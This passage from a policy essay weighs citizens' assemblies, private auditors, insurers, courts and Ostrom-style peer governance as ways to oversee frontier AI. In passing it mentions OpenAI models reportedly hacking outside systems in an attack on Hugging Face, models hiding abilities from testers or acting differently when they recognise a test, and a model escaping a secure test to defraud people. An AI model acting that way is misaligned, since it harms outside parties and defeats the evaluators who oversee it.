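| Small groups | Members talk in groups of about ten | Facilitators, who decide whom to call on and what to write down |
| Vote | Members vote on recommendations | Whoever drafts the wording |
| Handover | The sponsor receives the recommendations | The sponsor, who can usually ignore them |

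Most people invited by lottery decline, so those who take part are not a random sample of the public. Suppose half the public worries about AI, and 10% of worried people accept the invitation but only 5% of everyone else does. Two-thirds of the volunteers will then be worried, and matching them to the population by age and sex may do little to correct this. Organisers can also match people's opinions, as Britain's climate assembly did in 2020, but they have to guess beforehand which opinions will matter.

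### Changing minds and changing laws

The political scientist James Fishkin has run many of the best experiments on deliberation. In 2019 he and his colleagues brought roughly 500 American voters to Texas for a long weekend of briefings and discussion, and also surveyed about 800 similar people who stayed at home. Among the Republicans who came, support for making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply to enter legally fell from 79% to 40%. Among the Democrats who came, support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. The people at home changed their minds much less.

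Discussion alone doesn't reliably make people more moderate. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie gathered small groups of liberals in Boulder, Colorado, and separate groups of conservatives in Colorado Springs. The groups had no briefings and no opponents to talk to, and most members held more extreme views afterward. Mixed groups and a good facilitator probably account for some of Fishkin's success.

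The briefings given to randomly chosen citizens may influence what they decide. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied a 12-person jury on the future of an Australian coastal road and reported in 2003 that jurors changed their minds mostly while gathering information, before the formal discussion began. The group was tiny, but if the pattern is general, the people who write the briefing and choose the witnesses have more influence than the facilitators.

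These experiments are good evidence that ordinary people will study a hard subject and reconsider their views. They can't show that the new views are more correct, because there is no agreed set of right answers on immigration policy to compare them with.

Citizens' assemblies sometimes lead to changes in the law. In 2017, 64% of the voting members of an Irish assembly backed abortion without restriction as to reasons, and the next year 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. In *Democracy without division*, a sceptical review of Landemore's latest book, Rentoul (2026) credits Irish assemblies with helping politicians overcome inertia on abortion and same-sex marriage, but considers France's climate convention a failure. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on the proposals of the convention's 150 members "without filter", but the members later gave his government's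 response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found in 2020 that public authorities had carried out more than half the recommendations in about three-quarters of the 55 cases for which it had data. That is a surprisingly good record, though officials may keep better track of the assemblies they listened to. Governments may also prefer to convene assemblies on questions where they already want to act, so it is hard to tell how much the citizens' recommendations changed what governments did.

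### Taiwan's afternoon on AI

Supporters of AI assemblies often cite Taiwan, where Audrey Tang's digital ministry convened one in March 2024 on using AI to protect the integrity of online information. The ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers and chose 447 people, whom Tang describes as statistically the same as the wider population. That seems overstated, because Participedia, a database of public participation, records that 12 of the 44 discussion groups consisted of people who worked in digital fields.

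Members met online for one afternoon, using a platform from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. AI software displayed transcripts, summarised the discussion and encouraged quiet people to speak. Each group of ten could put forward only ideas that everyone in it could accept, which, as Tang explains, excluded the most drastic proposals.

The rule that everyone at a table must be able to live with a proposal has a large effect on the outcome. If 5% of the public can't live with a proposal, a random table of ten has a 60% chance of containing none of them. If 30% can't live with it, the chance is under 3%. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. If most of the rest couldn't live with a pause, almost no table would send it forward unless people changed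 their minds during the discussion. The rule helps find what people have in common, but it favours the status quo.

The law that followed in Taiwan is tougher than most. It lets the government fine online platforms up to NT$25 million (about $780,000) if they don't remove a fraudulent advertisement within 24 hours of a government notice, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Tang says that 85% of the assembly agreed on the package, that several parties supported the legislation, and that advertisements impersonating people fell by 94% within a year.

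The assembly's part in this is less clear than Tang suggests. The cabinet approved its anti-fraud bills less than seven weeks after the assembly (Taipei Times, 2024), so officials had probably started drafting them before it met. The bills also contained longer prison sentences and new police powers, which were outside the assembly's main topics. Ministry figures reproduced in a Japanese wiki page, *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している*, show that support for heavy fines on platforms that misuse AI was already about 90% before the discussion and was 85.5% after it. The assembly may have given politicians useful confidence that the public would back them against Google and Facebook, but it doesn't seem to have created that support.

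Tang says that Taiwan now convenes assemblies for every category of AI risk and recruits people harmed by each kind of system. Recruiting this way should bring in useful knowledge about everyday accidents, but it moves away from random selection and can't work for a catastrophe that hasn't harmed anyone yet.

Elsewhere, assemblies on AI are mostly still proposals. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report proposing a permanent one for Britain, and Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics* reports that an Irish parliamentary committee has recommended one too. California chose a looser method. Its Engaged California programme, which Wang, Lee and Tang (2026) discuss, began asking residents in May how AI automation affects their work. Anyone in the state can answer, so people who feel strongly will probably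 be overrepresented.

### What AI companies have asked the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried to train a model on principles from the public. They called the method Collective Constitutional AI, because Anthropic trains its models on a written list of principles that it calls a constitution. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles online and voted on each other's proposals, but didn't meet to discuss them. Roughly half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The company then trained a model on the public's constitution and found it less biased in some respects than a model trained on the standard one.

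Anthropic used very little of this in its products. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. According to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, a small team inside the company wrote its new January 2026 constitution with input from Claude and a few outside experts.

In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for collecting public input. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what the company's reach could support.

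Meta's exercises are the closest to real deliberation. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries met online in small groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Two later forums on generative AI each had more than 1,000 participants. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, participants in one of these forums discussed whether chatbots should seem human and whether people should be allowed to have romantic relationships with them.

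All these companies chose their own questions, mainly about how a product should behave. A company can learn a lot by asking people whether its chatbot should remember past conversations, but it risks much more by asking whether it should release its next model, because they might say no.

### An assembly to set the pace

In September, Landemore and Tang proposed a global assembly that would address that harder question. It would consider the pace of frontier AI and serve as a witness that rival laboratories and governments could all trust. It would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both the laboratories and national governments.

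Landemore had set out a route to a global assembly a month earlier. It has three stages:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. AI models combine the answers into a draft within months.
2. People from around the world discuss and correct the draft online, with AI facilitators.
3. Countries hold their own assemblies, and referendums where possible. A final global assembly, which the United Nations would convene, then accepts, amends or replaces the draft.

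She admits that the first stage would be unrepresentative and that AI models could distort the answers. *The Economist* compared the values of 25 leading models with those of people in 88 countries, and found that the models' values were often more extreme than those of the average person in any of the countries.

No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades because governments and campaigners kept citing it. She adds that countries or companies that refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research and to preferential deals on chips. That threat would work on a small country but would be much weaker against the United States, which has a great deal of control over who gets advanced chips.

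Fair representation wouldn't help with this problem. If a global assembly of 1,000 people matched the world's population, about 170 members would come from China and 40 from the United States. The other 790 would have a legitimate interest in the outcome, but neither government is likely to let them decide how fast its AI industry develops. Chinese members might also find it dangerous to disagree publicly with their government.

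The assembly would still depend on technical evaluators to detect a hidden training run, but it could appoint them and set the thresholds they use. Because the assembly would have no stake in the race to build advanced AI, it would be a more credible employer than the laboratories.

Landemore has also supported giving citizens' assemblies more immediate power. She and the philosopher John Tasioulas suggested that a world citizens' assembly could replace or join the appointed members of OpenAI's board, according to Democracy Without Borders, a campaign group. Such an assembly could give orders to at least one laboratory. But when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, employees and investors revolted, and he was back within five days. It isn't clear that randomly chosen citizens would have resisted that pressure for longer.

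### Slow, public and easy to ignore

France's climate convention took about nine months. If the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it will nearly quadruple over nine months. An AI assembly that took as long would probably end up judging a different model from the one it first studied.

Vergne, in *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, proposes several citizens' juries that work in parallel and can reconvene quickly. Taiwan's discussion took only an afternoon, but an afternoon isn't long enough to understand how a model might hide its abilities from testers. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, has a better answer: keep assemblies out of emergencies. The assemblies would decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and what officials may do in a crisis, and afterwards they would judge whether the officials had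 behaved properly. Specialists would diagnose the technical problem. For instance, members could take months to agree that officials must suspend any model that breaks into a hospital's computers, and officials could then suspend such a model within the hour.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know how to misuse a model, just as the risk of a wrongful release grows with the number of developers. Vetting the assembly's members would lower the risk, but an intelligence agency would then decide who was fit to serve, which a lottery is supposed to prevent. An assembly that only sets a limit on risk avoids the problem because it doesn't need to see dangerous details.

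Sponsors' control of the agenda is also a problem, though members don't always do what sponsors want. Rentoul calls the French convention a device for getting round public resistance to petrol taxes. If that was its purpose, it failed, because the members declined to propose a new carbon tax. If an AI company asked an assembly how to make rapid development safe, the members could similarly tell it to slow down, but the company wouldn't have to publish their answer.

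Assemblies also disband. *AI and Democratic Publics*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to such temporary groups and too little to lasting publics. A trade union or a patients' association can still complain next year if a minister breaks a promise, but by then most members of an assembly will have gone back to their jobs. A law requiring the government to answer each recommendation by a fixed date would help.

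### Reactors and nuclear waste

The AI assemblies in Switzerland and Taiwan were not about catastrophes. Two assemblies on nuclear power came closer.

In 2017, South Korea's new president, Moon Jae-in, wanted to move away from nuclear power, but builders had already finished almost 30% of two new reactors. He stopped the work and promised to accept the verdict of a citizens' panel. Over about a month, 471 people studied material from both supporters and opponents of the reactors, then spent a weekend questioning experts from each side. Their average score on a short factual quiz roughly doubled. 59.5% voted to finish the reactors, and Moon complied, although he had campaigned against them. A smaller majority also wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power in the long run.

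South Australia had the opposite result in 2016. An expert commission had recommended that the state earn money by storing other countries' nuclear waste. Two-thirds of a jury of more than 300 people said the state should not pursue the idea under any circumstances. Many jurors distrusted the economic forecasts and the government's ability to manage the project. The premier dropped the plan the following year.

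Both groups had to decide which experts to believe and whether the danger was worth it. They could do this without calculating the probability of a meltdown or a leak. The South Australian jurors could refuse without an estimate of their own because they thought the proposal's supporters hadn't proved their case. Similarly, if METR told an AI assembly that a company's evidence of safety was inadequate, the assembly's members wouldn't need to understand the evidence in detail to say that the company should wait.

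Opinion polls are a poor guide to what a citizens' assembly on AI would decide. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in five polls of Americans this year, between 55% and 77% said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But deliberation made Taiwan's citizens slightly less keen on fining platforms, and more than a third of Koreans were undecided about the reactors before the panel met. People who hope or fear that an assembly would stop the AI race may be mistaken.

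### When the experts are wrong

Only assembly members vote, so expertise formally gives nobody a special say. In practice, members may completely follow an expert who appears as a witness.

Michigan's redistricting commission is a good test because its 13 randomly chosen citizens make the final decision on the state's electoral districts. Voters created it in 2018 to take that job away from politicians. In *Lottocracy as a Protector of Democracy?*, Bagenstos (2026) judges its first round of maps an overall success, and they scored very well on fairness between the parties. He helped draft the constitutional amendment that created the commission, so he isn't a neutral observer, but he is frank about its main failure.

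The commissioners hired one outside lawyer to advise them on voting rights. Their experts wrongly told them to keep the Black share of the voting-age population in the relevant districts between 35% and 45%. Detroit residents objected loudly and the commissioners had doubts, but they deferred to the experts almost entirely. A federal court later threw out several Detroit-area districts as unconstitutional racial gerrymanders because the commission had relied too heavily on race when it drew them.

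The amendment carefully protected the commission from politicians but gave it no comparable protection from experts. Bagenstos wants commissioners to hear from lawyers who really disagree, and to be confident enough to settle the question themselves, as elected legislators do. An AI assembly could follow that advice by letting a developer's scientists and their critics question each other in front of the members.

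This would work well for published evidence. If the evidence is secret, the critics will know only what the developer has shown them, and the members will hear two interpretations of the same report. Michigan's commissioners, by contrast, heard from Detroit residents who knew their own neighbourhoods and told them the experts were wrong.

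## Can auditors, insurers and courts replace a regulator?

Hardly anyone outside an AI company knows its unreleased models well, so someone has to go into the company and check. That could be a government inspector, a private auditor, an insurer setting a premium, or a lawyer with a court order for the company's emails. Many people who don't want an AI regulator would rely on auditors, insurers and lawyers instead.

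### Overseers that compete for customers

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a market in regulation. The government would decide what results it wants, such as a limit on accidents, and license several private firms to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to buy oversight from one of these firms, but could choose which one and switch later. Hadfield and Clark expected competition to produce better tools for oversight, many of them using AI.

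Judging private regulators by their results should work reasonably well for common accidents, which a government can count, but much less well for catastrophes. Suppose the government will tolerate a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per year, and one private regulator lets its clients run a 1% chance. There is still about a 90% chance that nothing will have happened after ten years, in which case that regulator will look as good as one that respected the limit.

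Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, borrowed heavily from Hadfield and Clark but made the system voluntary. It would work like this:

1. A legislature authorises a government commission to license private oversight bodies that have technical credibility and are independent of industry.
2. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards. A developer can apply to any of them, or to none.
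3. The body certifies developers that meet its standards and audits them once a year.
4. A certified developer gets a "safe harbour". If a customer misuses its model, the victims can't sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that compensates people for wrongful injury.
5. The developer loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the body withdraws its certificate.
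6. The commission reviews each body periodically and can revoke its licence for negligence, such as ignoring a developer's violations.

Developers might all choose the most lenient body. The threat of losing the safe harbour is meant to prevent this. If a body lost its licence, every developer it had certified would lose the safe harbour, including those that had done nothing wrong. Suppose a strict overseer costs a developer $20 million a year more than a lax one, and losing the safe harbour would cost it $500 million. The lax overseer then costs the developer less on average, unless its yearly risk of losing its licence is at least four percentage points higher than the strict one's.

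That may be hard to achieve. Ball wants revocation only for serious misconduct, which might come to light only after a disaster. And if one lax body had certified most of the frontier companies, revocation would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits at once. American prosecutors faced a similar problem in 2005, when they caught the accounting firm KPMG selling illegal tax shelters. They settled instead of putting the firm on trial, and many observers thought they did so partly because only four big accounting firms were left.

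The safe harbour also disadvantages victims, who never chose the model and would lose the right to sue its developer. Ball suggests milder versions, such as limiting the protection to incidents that cause less than $500 million of damage.

### What California enacted

California's SB 813 initially resembled this plan, and its sponsor was Fathom, an organisation where Ball had been a fellow. A version from March 2025 gave developers of certified models immunity from civil suits, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May, the bill only required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and a victim could try to disprove this, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A later draft would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce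 objected that no seven people could know enough to set standards for fields as different as healthcare and finance, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

The final law contains neither the legal protection nor the commission. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide who can become an "independent verification organisation", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants must show they have the expertise to assess an AI system's risks, and must submit the tests they plan to use. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also write procedures for suspending a verifier over conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity.

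No developer has to hire a verifier, and a verifier may charge the company it assesses the market rate as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. If somebody sues a developer, an audit that followed the state's standards counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. California has kept the licensing Ball proposed but dropped his reward for taking part. A developer might still want an audit to reassure customers or to show a jury that it was careful.

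The companion law, AB 1405, regulates anyone who audits the internal controls that an AI company needs in order to comply with state law. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or carry out such an audit without registering with the state. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the main duties:

- Auditors can't have a financial or other interest in the company that would be likely to impair their independence, and can't audit their own work.
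- Nobody can help audit something they had a major part in at the company during the previous 12 months.
- Each report must say what the auditor couldn't examine.
- Auditors must keep their records for ten years and can't punish employees who report misconduct.

An auditor that breaks these rules can lose its registration, after a chance to fix the problem, and the state can refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's standards count as meeting the independence rules.

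An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law forbids this only during the audit, so an auditor could take a job there as soon as the audit ends. The audit report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing, Xinhua reports.

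Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs and the company must publish a summary of the findings. Auditors are supposed to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but AI has very few. In a letter the committee quotes, business groups call the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They were arguing against an auditing bill, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), which is much friendlier to outside audits, also says it is notoriously hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

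### A promise at the White House

The federal government has relied on a promise, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists its four points: controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

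The accord is one page long. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026), but it is not legally binding and doesn't name any auditors (Human Resources Director, *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too*, 2026). A company that breaks a promise faces no penalty under the accord, though the Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat a false public promise as deceptive.

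In December the White House published deadlines for AI companies. By December 31 each company should have a team that monitors model safety, an external auditor, and a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Companies may therefore have auditors a month before they have standards to audit against. There is no deadline for finishing the audits, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

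| Arrangement | Must a frontier developer hire an auditor? | Who chooses the auditor | Main consequence of breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | The developer, from registered auditors starting January 1, 2029 | The auditor can lose its registration |
| Illinois | Yes, every year, if revenue exceeds $500 million | The developer | The state can see the audit report and enforce the law |
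| Joint Commitment | It has promised to | The developer | None in the accord |

The libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the accord. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but notes that other questions remain unanswered. With the accord, all six companies have now publicly accepted that outsiders should check their work, but in all three arrangements the developer chooses its own auditor.

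### What happens when the factory pays the inspector

The best evidence on that problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires its most polluting factories to have outside auditors measure their emissions every year. The state certified the auditors, but the factories chose and paid them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in 2013.

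Researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system. The regulator chose an auditor for each of these factories by lottery. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so their income no longer depended on the factory's opinion of them. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some of the factories, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

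Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, one of the main air pollutants. The engineers' measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass off an illegal reading as a legal one. The factories responded by cutting their pollution an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest ones made most of the cuts.

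The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show exactly how much each contributed. But it suggests that California's ban on fees that depend on the result will not be enough. Gujarat's auditors had a reason to report good news even without a bonus for it, because they knew that a factory could hire someone else the next year.

An AI version of Gujarat's reform would have a public body assign auditors to developers and pay the auditors from a fund that all developers contribute to. Anthropic called for something close to this in June 2026, with government money or pooled funding for evaluators, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Repeating the measurements would be harder than in Gujarat, where engineers could put a probe in the same chimney. An AI model may behave differently in a second test, especially if it recognises the test.

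Before 2008, banks that turned mortgages into bonds chose and paid the credit rating agencies that graded those bonds. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that in 2006 Moody's gave its highest grade to 30 mortgage securities every working day, and that 83% of them were eventually downgraded.

Some of this was honest error. The agencies' models underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the country at once, and many investors made the same mistake. But the agencies also knew that a bank that disliked a rating could take its business to another agency.

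More competition among rating agencies doesn't seem to have helped. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn reported in 2011 that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave corporate bonds higher ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults less well. This is a serious warning for regulatory markets, which depend on overseers competing for business from the companies they oversee.

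The rating agencies also had official status. American rules let some banks and funds hold certain bonds only if an approved agency had graded them highly, so a high grade was valuable even to a buyer who didn't believe it. Ball's safe harbour would give AI certificates the same kind of value. Ball intends the threat of losing a licence to counteract this, but the big rating agencies kept their official status after the crisis.

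Supporters of AI audits reply that auditors have reputations to protect. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after it approved Enron's false accounts. But the risk to its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving those accounts.

### When the damage is bigger than the company

An insurer has a better reason than an auditor to be accurate, because it has to pay if it underestimates the risk. But developers need insurance only if they can be held liable for harm.

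One attraction of liability for people who distrust regulators is that officials do not need to know which precautions a company should take. A developer that must pay for the damage it causes has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and it probably knows best which precautions those are.

The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1986 why this fails when a company can't pay for the damage it causes. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and its model could cause $1 trillion of damage. A new safeguard would cost $2 billion and cut the chance of this disaster from 1% to 0.5%.

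- For society, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of 0.5% × $1 trillion = $5 billion, so it is well worth $2 billion.
- The developer can't lose more than the $100 billion it has. The safeguard saves it 0.5% × $100 billion = $0.5 billion, so it keeps the $2 billion.

In general, a company that cares only about money will pay for a precaution if the cost is less than

(reduction in the chance of disaster) × (the damage or the company's assets, whichever is smaller)

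A government could require the developer to buy insurance, and a good insurer would charge less if the developer installed the safeguard. But the safeguard pays for itself only if at least $400 billion is at stake, since 0.5% of $400 billion is $2 billion. The developer would therefore need $300 billion of insurance on top of its own assets. That is over 40% of the capital held by all the world's reinsurers (the companies that insure insurers) at the end of 2024, according to the broker Aon.

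The leading AI companies are worth more than the one in this example. Basu cites reports that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion and that Anthropic expected to be worth over $2 trillion. On paper, they could pay for a very large accident, though much of that value would vanish after a disaster. They couldn't pay for a pandemic like Covid-19, which David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 would cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. A small company that releases a downloadable model could pay for much less.

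The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to give developers a financial reason to prevent disasters they could never pay for. When an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, he would let the court add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. If there were about 100 such near misses for every $1 trillion disaster, each near miss would cost an extra $10 billion, which a large company could pay. But a court would have to estimate the ratio of near misses to disasters, and experts disagree about AI risk by orders of magnitude. The proposal also does nothing about a catastrophe that comes without an earlier near miss.

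Insurers have so far been wary of AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the American industry, has offered insurers clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Some newer companies sell AI insurance, including the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which links its cover to an audit of the customer's AI agents. Policies like this cover ordinary losses, such as those caused by a chatbot giving a customer false information.

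Insurance can probably do the most good with accidents caused by AI agents, which are common enough for insurers to learn from claims and mostly small enough for them to pay. Insurers have improved safety before. In the 1890s, American fire insurers began to fund the electrical testing that grew into Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark is still on millions of appliances. But the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers usually do little to make their customers safer, partly because competitors can use what an insurer learns about safety without paying for it.

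### California against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

A lawsuit can uncover evidence that outsiders can't otherwise get. METR investigated the attack on terms that OpenAI had agreed to, whereas a court can order a company to hand over documents and make its executives testify. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If California can use such evidence to prove this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

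Even Ball, a prominent critic of liability, would probably allow a case like this one. He wrote in 2025 that a developer should probably be liable if a model escaped from a secure test and began to defraud people. He objects to suing developers over what their customers do, and compares AI to the telephone network, since nobody can sue the phone company because a swindler made a call. The comparison is reasonable for fraud but weaker for pathogens, because an AI model, unlike a phone line, could give a customer instructions for making one.

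He also has practical objections. Victims receive only about half the money awarded in American tort cases. Most cases end in a settlement or a dismissal, so they set no precedent for other companies. Lawyers tend to sue whoever has the most money, even if someone else was more to blame. And the standards would come from "judges and juries with no particular expertise", in whatever order the accidents occurred.

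People who want more lay control might see that last objection as an advantage. Jurors are ordinary citizens, chosen largely by lot, who hear experts from both sides cross-examine each other's claims, much as Bagenstos recommends for citizens' commissions. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, a jury can also make a company pay. But it judges only one accident, after it has happened. California filed its suit four months after the attack, and a verdict could take years. By then, OpenAI will have replaced the models involved several times.

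### Who chooses the experts?

Of these arrangements, only a jury gives laypeople the final say, and even a jury will need experts to explain what OpenAI's agents did. Private regulators and auditors are specialists by definition. An insurer that gives a discount for a safeguard needs someone who can tell whether it works.

The state also remains involved in almost all of these alternatives. It would license Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, and it decides who may audit AI companies in California. It would have to make developers buy insurance, since those who think a disaster is unlikely won't buy enough on their own. In the case against OpenAI, the state is the plaintiff. The Joint Commitment involves the state least and has the weakest means of enforcement.

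Insurers and courts could do much of a regulator's work on everyday accidents, because they will have plenty of claims to learn from and most companies can afford to pay. For catastrophes, auditors would have to do most of the work, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that they do it honestly when a public body assigns them, pays them and repeats some of their tests. A public body that did all this for frontier AI would be a small regulator, even without the power to block a release, and would need its own technical staff and access to the developers' models.

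## Can networks of peers keep a technology safe?

Honest auditing seems to need a public body behind it, but some groups have policed their own members for centuries with little government help. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied many of them, and people who want to spread authority over AI often cite her work.

### Farmers who watch each other

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a pasture will ruin it, because each herder gains from adding another animal while everyone shares the damage. He thought only private ownership or state control could save it. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) described people who had saved their pastures, forests and water supplies by making and enforcing their own rules.

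One of her examples is the farmland around Valencia in Spain, where rain is scarce and farmers depend on canals from the River Turia. When water is low, as it usually is, the farms on a canal take it in a fixed order. When his turn comes, a farmer may use as much as he needs, provided he wastes none, but he misses his turn if he isn't ready. So he waits near the canal, where he can easily see whether the man ahead is cheating. The farmers on each canal elect a syndic, who must farm land on that canal and who appoints guards to patrol it.

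Every Thursday the syndics of seven canals meet outside the cathedral as a water court, the Tribunal de las Aguas. There are no lawyers. The syndic whose canal is in dispute takes no part in the decision, and the others rule on the spot, using that canal's regulations. Afterwards they may meet to settle matters that affect all seven canals, such as when to start rationing.

Fifteenth-century records of fines survive from nearby Castellón, which had a similar system. Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 farmers each had some 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 in all. The records show about 200 thefts, a rate of 0.8%. Even if the guards missed three thefts for every one they caught, farmers would still have obeyed the rules about 97% of the time, although the usual fine was a few pennies.

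Ostrom drew eight principles from the groups that had lasted. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) split three of the principles in two and checked them all against 77 cases. A case counted as support for a principle if the group followed it and succeeded, or ignored it and failed.

| Principle | Cases for and against | Frontier AI |
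|---|---|---|
| The members and the resource have clear boundaries | Members: 53 to 10; resource: 29 to 13 | Few developers, but anyone can copy a downloadable model |
| Rules suit local conditions, and members' benefits match their contributions | Conditions: 25 to 5; benefits: 20 to 2 | Developers take the profit, and strangers share the risk |
| People who must follow the rules can help change them | 36 to 13 | Companies help write standards; most people at risk don't |
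| Monitors check behaviour, and they answer to the members | Checking: 50 to 13; answering: 35 to 3 | Outside monitors mostly need an invitation |
| Penalties start small and grow | 25 to 11 | Fines in the EU, none in the Joint Commitment |
| Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 32 to 10 | Lawsuits that may take years |
| The government lets the group make its own rules | 35 to 16 | Mostly, in the United States |
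| Large systems have several layers | 34 to 17 | Several layers with weak links between them |

In the strongest result, groups succeeded in 27 of the 28 cases where monitors answered to the members, but in only 2 of the 10 where they didn't. This agrees with the experiment in Gujarat, where auditors became more honest once they stopped depending on the factories.

But these are correlations, and some could mislead. In one study of 95 Indian forests that Cox and colleagues cite, forests with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards when a forest was already in trouble. *Explaining success and failure in the commons* (Baggio, Barnett and colleagues, 2016) re-examined 69 of the cases and found that any single principle is a very poor predictor of whether a group will succeed. Successful groups followed an average of 8.7 of the 11 principles and sub-principles,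 compared with 4.3 for unsuccessful ones. AI companies that adopted only one or two of the principles, such as writing their own rules, would have little reason to expect Valencia's results.

### Do AI companies share a commons?

Frontier developers resemble Valencia's farmers in some ways. There are only a few of them, they deal with each other year after year, and a disaster at one would hurt them all.

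After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams that include engineers from other companies to inspect each plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees described in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how the institute shamed the worst performers in front of other chief executives. But its years of private complaints about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania achieved little. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then condemned the owner's management to the company's board, and the two top executives soon left. Peer pressure probably worked in the end because the regulator had already acted.

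Reactors are also much easier to inspect than AI models. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, list five conditions that make a shared resource easier to govern:

1. People can monitor the resource and its users cheaply.
2. The resource, the technology and the number of users change at a moderate pace.
3. Members meet often and know each other well.
4. They can keep outsiders away at low cost.
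5. They support monitoring and enforcement.

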